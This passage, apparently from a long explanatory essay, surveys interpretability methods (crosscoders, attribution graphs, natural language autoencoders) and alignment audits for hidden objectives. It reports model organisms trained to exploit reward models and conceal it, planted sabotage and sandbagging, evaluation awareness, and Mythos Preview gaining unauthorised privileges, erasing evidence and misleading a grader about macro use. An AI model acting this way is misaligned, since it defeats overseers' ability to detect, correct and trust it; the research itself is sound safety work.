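Seed dependence makes features hard to follow over time. If each checkpoint has its own SAE, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the model lost a feature or the next SAE missed it. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this with a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000 (level D). They used text from SlimPajama, a public dataset,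 so they did not need Pythia's own training data.

The crosscoder runs the same text through every checkpoint $\theta$ and combines the resulting activations $a^\theta(x)$ into a single set of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}$$

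A feature has one strength for a given token but a different direction at each checkpoint. The sparsity penalty also depends on the length of these directions, so training shrinks a direction almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help. The length at each checkpoint therefore measures how strongly the model had the feature at that time. Ge and colleagues checked this measure against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a feature in the activations.

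Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network at step 0, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Many of these responded to single tokens, which fits the features that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted. Around the same step, most features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. Until then the model had mainly been learning how often words and pairs of words occur.

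A dictionary of the final model's features does not show when each one formed. It might include one single-token feature left over from the random weights and another that the model learned, with no way to tell them apart. Heap and colleagues could compare trained and untrained networks only by their average scores, whereas a crosscoder can show when individual features formed.

More complex features tended to peak later in training, though the correlation was only moderate (0.31 across 100 features rated for complexity by Claude Sonnet 4). In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction mechanism, which depends on a record of the previous token. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear much earlier in Pythia models, around step 1,000.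 The two results may be compatible, because Yin and Steinhardt measured the behaviour of attention heads, while Ge and colleagues tracked features in the activations of one middle layer, and those features could keep developing long after the heads first form.

Ge and colleagues also connected features to behaviour. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later. Three different features contributed most to the right answer at different points in training. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the behaviour, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. As with the name movers in Pythia, the final weights would show only the last of these arrangements.

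The crosscoder needs more memory and computation as the number of checkpoints grows, and the tasks studied were simple enough for Pythia to handle. Because a feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, the crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes, but not easily one that comes to respond to different text. That change would probably show up as one feature fading and another emerging. Training a crosscoder also starts from random weights, so a second run might divide the same history into somewhat different features.

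## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how some features lead to others. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing those connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, when the model produced one token.

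The method requires only level A, but outsiders do not have Haiku's weights and so cannot repeat the study.

### From a model to a graph

MLPs are hard to trace because they are nonlinear, which means that the effect of one feature through an MLP depends on what else is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for them. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

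$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active on each token.

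Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths through the graphs. Models often repeat and amplify the same information layer after layer, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole series of single-layer features. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

To build the graph for a prompt, the researchers:

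1. Run the model and save its attention patterns, which record how strongly each position attends to each earlier one. These patterns stay fixed from then on, as do the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, and add back the difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs as error terms.
3. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the likely output tokens.
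4. Prune the parts that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

After the second step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way Haiku does.

### One edge in numbers

With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

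$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that stays constant for the prompt. Suppose a "Texas" feature is active at the word "Dallas" with a strength of 4, and the target is a "say Austin" feature at the last word. An attention head has to carry the signal between the two positions. If the head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, and each unit of the signal it delivers raises the target's input by 1, then $w$ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With two other invented sources, the target's total input is:

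| Source | Activation | Fixed weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error term | – | – | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

If the target's threshold is 1, the target is active with a strength of 2.9. Without "Texas", its input would be 0.9, and it would switch off. On another prompt, the head might give "Dallas" an attention weight of only 0.1, which would shrink the same edge to 0.4. Each graph therefore describes a single prompt.

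To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and convert each edge into a share of its target's total input. "Texas" supplies 2.0 of the 3.5 entering "say Austin", or 57 per cent. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output "Austin", the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" counts for about 29 per cent. The researchers add up all such paths to give each node an influence score, then keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, but hundreds can remain, so the published diagrams are simplified further.

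### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by having memorised a similar sentence. The attribution graph contained both kinds of route. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

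The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They had fixed the features' labels and groups before these tests. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

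Some of these results are more informative than others. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it directly feeds, and Ameisen and colleagues say that this confirmation comes "for free". The effects further downstream, especially on the output, are the real test. The swap is the most convincing result because it produced the specific new answer predicted, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have done.

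This result does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough, so the researchers usually forced it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Swapping in places that are not US states required even larger changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

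### The rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important part of the circuit was active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The end of "grab it" activated features for its rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

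When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added a "green" feature taken from another poem, which changed the last word only when they added it at the line break. If the feature simply made "green" more likely, adding it later in the line should have worked too. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

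The planned word also affected the words before it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". These experiments are good evidence that the model plans in a limited sense. It represents a word it may write later, and that representation helps determine the words leading up to it.

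Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the attribution graphs do not show that Haiku always plans. In the rest, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs cannot distinguish the two.

A later study found the same plan in a larger model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave the couplet to Claude Opus 4.6 and used a pair of language models that translate activations into text and back. At the line break, the text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer Opus toward ending the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.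 The result helps confirm the earlier finding by a different method, though on the same couplet.

### The tool that returned 492

Researchers can see more clearly what features do in arithmetic, because they can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at around 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, with the tens digit still right. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. This doesn't match the two routes in the graph, so a model's own explanation is a poor substitute for the graph.

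The same kind of feature helped explain a puzzling behavior in 2026. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

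The transcript alone doesn't show whether Opus misread the tool's output or overrode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' attribution graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output, so the model had registered the tool's wrong result. When Opus wrote its answer, it attended to both numbers, but more strongly to the one it had already computed, and it answered 491.

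This explains where the reported number came from, but not whether Opus meant to mislead the user. The text translations of its activations mentioned deception only when it wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had noticed the conflict, rather than planned to hide it. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features would be a stronger test of the graph's explanation, which predicts that Opus would then be more likely to report 492.

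### How faithful are the graphs?

The main objection to attribution graphs is that they describe a substitute model, which may reach the same outputs in a different way. Without the error terms, the substitute is not very close to the original. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model, and the largest had an error of about 11.5 per cent. When it replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same half the time. This test excluded easy cases, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

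Even a more accurate reconstruction would not show that the graph matches the model's mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges repeated steps, so its graph did not show this reinforcement. If the original model also does this, the shorter and more readable graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

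Ameisen and colleagues reply that they use graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test in the original model. They also measured how well the graphs predict the results of such tests. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, but researchers still need to run them.

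Ameisen and colleagues got worse results when they made the same change in the substitute and in the 18-layer model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over later layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were if anything slightly less faithful by this measure. They concluded that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. Their successful interventions usually changed whole groups of features, at whichever layer gave the largest effect, so these tests were easier to pass than tests of a graph's detailed predictions would be.

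Fixing the attention patterns causes a different problem, because the graph then shows what information moved but not why it moved. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head would complete it with "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the new one, and leaves out the step that matched the second "Aunt" to the first. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the correct option without showing how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. In the rigged-tool case, such a graph can show that Opus attended more to its own answer, but not why.

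Graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, an investigator has to find out why these features were inactive, but a standard graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, and an unknown one, "Michael Batkin". In the graph for a deliberately garbled request for malware, error terms made up almost all the nodes on the garbled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

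Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as a biased selection of successes, each of which explains only a small part of what the model did. These limitations don't undermine the Dallas or rabbit results, which rest on interventions in Haiku itself, but they restrict what an auditor can conclude from a graph with nothing suspicious in it. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

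Researchers outside Anthropic can now test the method on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library for making the graphs, which can also be used through the website Neuronpedia. Anthropic also published graphs that it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. But the library needs a transcoder already trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and more than 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Transcoders may also share the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs. Barez and colleagues still list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

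### Why does the model plan at all?

An attribution graph can explain why Haiku wrote "rabbit" in this couplet, but not why a network trained to predict the next word learned to choose rhymes in advance. Perhaps training on poems encouraged it, because knowing the last word of a line makes the earlier words easier to predict. Planning could also have grown out of a more general ability. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study in which the activations at a paragraph break already contained information about the next paragraph's topic. Or fine-tuning may have strengthened a weak tendency that was already there. Any of these histories could have left the same "rabbit" feature at the line break, and Haiku would respond to the interventions in the same way.

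Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question how planning emerges during training and whether it does so abruptly. They also cite research that found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs of it in larger ones, but comparing finished models of different sizes does not show when planning forms in any one of them. Checkpoints (level D) could show whether general information about the next line appears before specific planned words do. To find out whether rhyming text is necessary for planning to develop, researchers would have to train a model without it (level E).

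Lindsey and colleagues do draw some conclusions about training from the finished model. Haiku has general "harmful request" features that are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant, the format used in fine-tuning. These receive input from features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly in ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. They infer that fine-tuning built the general features by combining concepts the model had already learned. This is a reasonable guess, but where a feature is active is only indirect evidence of when it formed. Examining Haiku before fine-tuning (level B) would test the guess directly. If it is right, the features for particular harms should already be there and the general ones should be missing.

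## Audits for hidden objectives

An attribution graph explains a single output, but an auditor has to find out whether anything is wrong with a model, often without knowing what to look for. The hardest case is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues and doesn't disclose. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw, so that they can check the auditor's answer.

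In the early successes at finding hidden objectives, auditors could use the training data as well as the final weights. Success with the final weights alone would be a strong argument for studying finished models.

### An organism that exploits its graders

A well-known organism is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose flaw is reward-model sycophancy. Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Reward models make mistakes, which an assistant can learn to exploit. This organism does whatever it believes reward models will score highly, whether or not that helps the user.

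Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model's makers trained it in two stages. First, the model read synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The makers then fine-tuned the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

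The chocolate is fairly easy to notice. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has all these odd habits because it learned that reward models favour them.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that attempted this. The agent could chat with the organism, inspect its internal features and search its training data. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers developed the agent on this organism, so both rates may overstate its ability. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to its success, which puts these audits at level C.

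The training data also entered the audit indirectly, through the SAE. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents in this earlier work succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own data and failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents. Removing the search tool would therefore not have reduced the audit to level A, because those documents had already shaped the SAE's dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access", and they worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way of searching the data.

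An auditor cannot count on such data existing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the examples responsible for a real flaw might be extremely rare, or that the flaw might not come from specific examples at all.

### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the audit again in May 2026 with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone.

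To read an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$, the researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt with a placeholder token in it, and put the activation where the placeholder's encoding would normally go. The verbaliser then writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after layer $\ell$. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its last activation into an estimate of $h$. Training minimises the average squared error:

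$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.8, and the NLA's error is 0.24, then the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

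The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of many text snippets, in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model reading each snippet would be thinking about. In early experiments without this step, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving. After this step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, without being given a correct explanation.

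That failure exposes the method's main weakness, which is that training rewards any text, true or not, from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The verbaliser and reconstructor could even develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the NLAs were probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently developed private codes in an artificial setting where the right answers were known.

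An explanation can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which explanations from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The explanations also contain many plain errors. For the carrot couplet, one explanation mentioned the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but can't check claims about what the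 model was thinking this way.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced these errors in NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Applying these rewards and penalties throughout training made the explanations vague. They also found that longer training on reconstruction does not always produce a better auditing tool. Every score they measured rose at first, but some later fell while the reconstructions kept improving. One that fell was the NLA's ability to reveal when an author had written a passage, which Qwen itself could not reliably report.

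### The audit without training data

For the new audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not include the synthetic documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the published auditing game. The auditor could always talk to the organism and, depending on the condition, could also use the NLA, the SAE, or a search of some or all of the training data.

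The agent submitted a report at the end of each run, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded it. The agent won if its report established that the organism contained knowledge of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The agent could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding the documents, or showing that the organism's internals represented its habits as reward-model biases.

In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the response, and read the NLA's explanations across the whole response. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. These explanations most often came from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

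According to Anthropic's summary, agents without any training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

| Data the agent could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| Pretraining text only, including the synthetic documents | Did well by search alone | No better |
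| All data, including fine-tuning | Worse than with pretraining text only | Better than without the NLA |

The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA, by contrast, helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

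Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search everything. Both groups had the pretraining text, so the difference lies in how they searched. The agents seemed to assume that a model's flaws come from fine-tuning, and those with the fine-tuning data spent most of their time on it. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. More access can make an audit worse when the auditor's time is limited.

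These results show that an auditor can find this objective without the model's training data, though not reliably. A developer could run the agent repeatedly. At a success rate of 13 per cent, five independent runs would include at least one success about half the time, but someone would still have to recognise the successful report. The rate cannot be compared with the 13 per cent from 2025, because the auditor, its software and the grading rules had all changed. One new rule gave agents credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old grader had undervalued. This correction was reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

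### Did the weights do all the work?

Training an NLA requires the final weights, generic text and a lot of computation, so the new audit formally counts as level A. But the researchers used earlier work on the same organism to help choose the layer. They trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model produced text about individual biases but not about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that later position for the NLAs in their general evaluations. An auditor who applied the same setting to an unfamiliar model with this flaw would probably have missed the objective.

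This problem may be fixable. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, and it became better at revealing information that is clearest in early layers. Auditors could also train several NLAs, but this would take several times as much compute. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

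The verbaliser began as a copy of the organism, so its weights also contained information about the Oxford study. When it wrote about reward-model biases, it might have decoded the idea from the activation, or it might have decoded only a recipe with chocolate and added the rest from its own weights. Either is enough to uncover the hidden objective, because the information originally came from the organism's weights. But the second would not show that the organism was representing reward models as it wrote the recipe.

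A verbaliser made from ordinary Haiku, which was not trained on the documents, could distinguish between the two explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test on simpler organisms, whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it. The verbalisers were made from the original models and had no exposure to the organisms. At positions where three organisms had received identical text, a verbaliser produced the right organism's word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another organism's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. So a verbaliser can recover information found in neither the prompt nor its own training, although a single word is much simpler than a theory about reward models.

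The grading also leaves some doubt, because the organism, the auditor and the grader were all Claude models, and models from one family may agree because they share assumptions. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus, the grader, agreed with them, which is better than trusting it outright. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the same criticism about shared assumptions of Anthropic's later safety tests.

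### Other planted flaws

An audit's success on one model organism may depend on how researchers planted the flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the reward-model sycophant using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The rebuilt model exploited even the five biases they had left out of its fine-tuning, which suggests that it had learned the general objective. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed that objective.

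They then examined it with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One feature was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, such as recommending films or adding needless decimal places, and also when it processed text about the Oxford study. This result is more favorable to SAEs than the one on Haiku. But the researchers found the feature by running the model on prompts from its own fine-tuning data, and they already had the list of biases. In ordinary text, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology. An auditor without those prompts or that list could easily have missed it, and the researchers did not run an audit to test this.

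*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russian interests. The auditing agent could not search any training data and was allowed ten guesses. By chatting with the model, it found the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using activations. It used a second model to write many fragments of raw text for the target to continue. SAEs provided little benefit overall, though in one case they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs.

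Auditors can find many planted flaws without training data or interpretability tools, partly because a model can reproduce parts of what it learned from. The best tool worked especially well on models trained on raw text documents describing the flaw. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and one model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. This led the auditing agent, which had no access to the training data, to discover that the model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

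This advantage shrank when the flaw came from demonstrations and the model had undergone the stronger form of training against confession. On those models the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a real model doesn't know how any flaw arose, so can't know which result applies. *AuditBench* also warns that flaws from narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually over ordinary training. Haiku's hidden objective began with synthetic documents, so it may be one of the easier kind to find.

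### Replies in Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to investigate a flaw that nobody had planted. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. An obvious explanation is that the model associated vodka with Russia.

The NLA explanations contradicted it. They referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The verbaliser was therefore probably not just inventing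 foreign speakers.

The model seemed to be looking for a hidden native language on almost no evidence. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty fine-tuning examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, and to infer which ones from small clues. The researchers later searched the training data and found such examples.

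Level A was enough to suggest the explanation, but level C was needed to confirm that the faulty data existed. The activations of one checkpoint showed that the model represented the user as Russian, but could not show whether the fine-tuning data contained mismatched pairs. The data alone might not have helped much either, because nobody would have known to look for that mistake among so many examples.

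In its summary, Anthropic says that this training data "caused" the behaviour, which is a slightly stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. The examples closely match the behaviour and are very likely the cause, but to establish this, the researchers would have to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching disappeared (level E). They report no such experiment. Checkpoints could have provided an easier check by showing whether the switching began when the model was first trained on the faulty examples.

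### Audits in 2026

The language-switching investigation was part of the audit Anthropic conducts before releasing a model. These audits mostly examine behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version on five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, and a human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur, because clear evidence from single conversations was lost among thousands of others.

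Other developers run similar tests. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) put Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of trials. Some auditors also examine training data. The agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) could read a customer's fine-tuning examples and question the resulting model before giving it a risk score from 0 to 10.

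Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. They can also fail when a model underperforms on purpose. *AuditBench* notes that in a December 2025 auditing game, auditors who could only query the models did not identify the ones that did this.

Anthropic now uses NLAs to look for a model's unstated suspicions that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted the response as "aware" if the NLA's explanation of any of them referred to a test. On a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 16 per cent of responses counted as aware, although the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent in real conversations.

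Because nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, the researchers tested the measure by changing how much each prompt looked like a test. Across 11 evaluations, making the prompts more realistic either lowered the measured awareness or left it the same, though several of the differences were too small to be conclusive. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

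Audits in 2026 use evidence from training as well as the final weights. The tools in Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 included attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), according to the system card, the report on the model's safety tests. The language-switching case came from early checkpoints. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists reward hacking during training as part of the evidence Anthropic considered. According to another outside summary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company Andon Labs tested earlier Mythos checkpoints in a simulated business competition and found them more aggressive than Opus 4.6.

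NLAs have also exposed problems in models still in training. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Mythos Preview that gained privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic also applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 before its training was complete, and found that it sometimes seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one.

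In each of these cases, auditors inspected a checkpoint as they would any other model, which can catch a fault while there is still time to correct the training. They did not study the training history, which would mean following the same internal structure through a series of checkpoints, for example to date when Opus 4.8 began to reason about graders or when a model learned to conceal something. Computation is one obstacle, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of even a single conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

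## Structures that earlier checkpoints explained differently

Researchers who followed internal structures through the training of smaller networks sometimes changed their view of what a structure was for. The clearest cases come from image classifiers, BERT (a 2018 language model), and small transformers trained on artificial data. Researchers had usually interpreted the finished networks first, which raises the question of whether more work on the final weights would have led to the same correction.

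### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, such as dogs or lorries. Some of its neurons respond much more to one category than to the rest. Researchers call these neurons class-selective and measure how selective they are with an index (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

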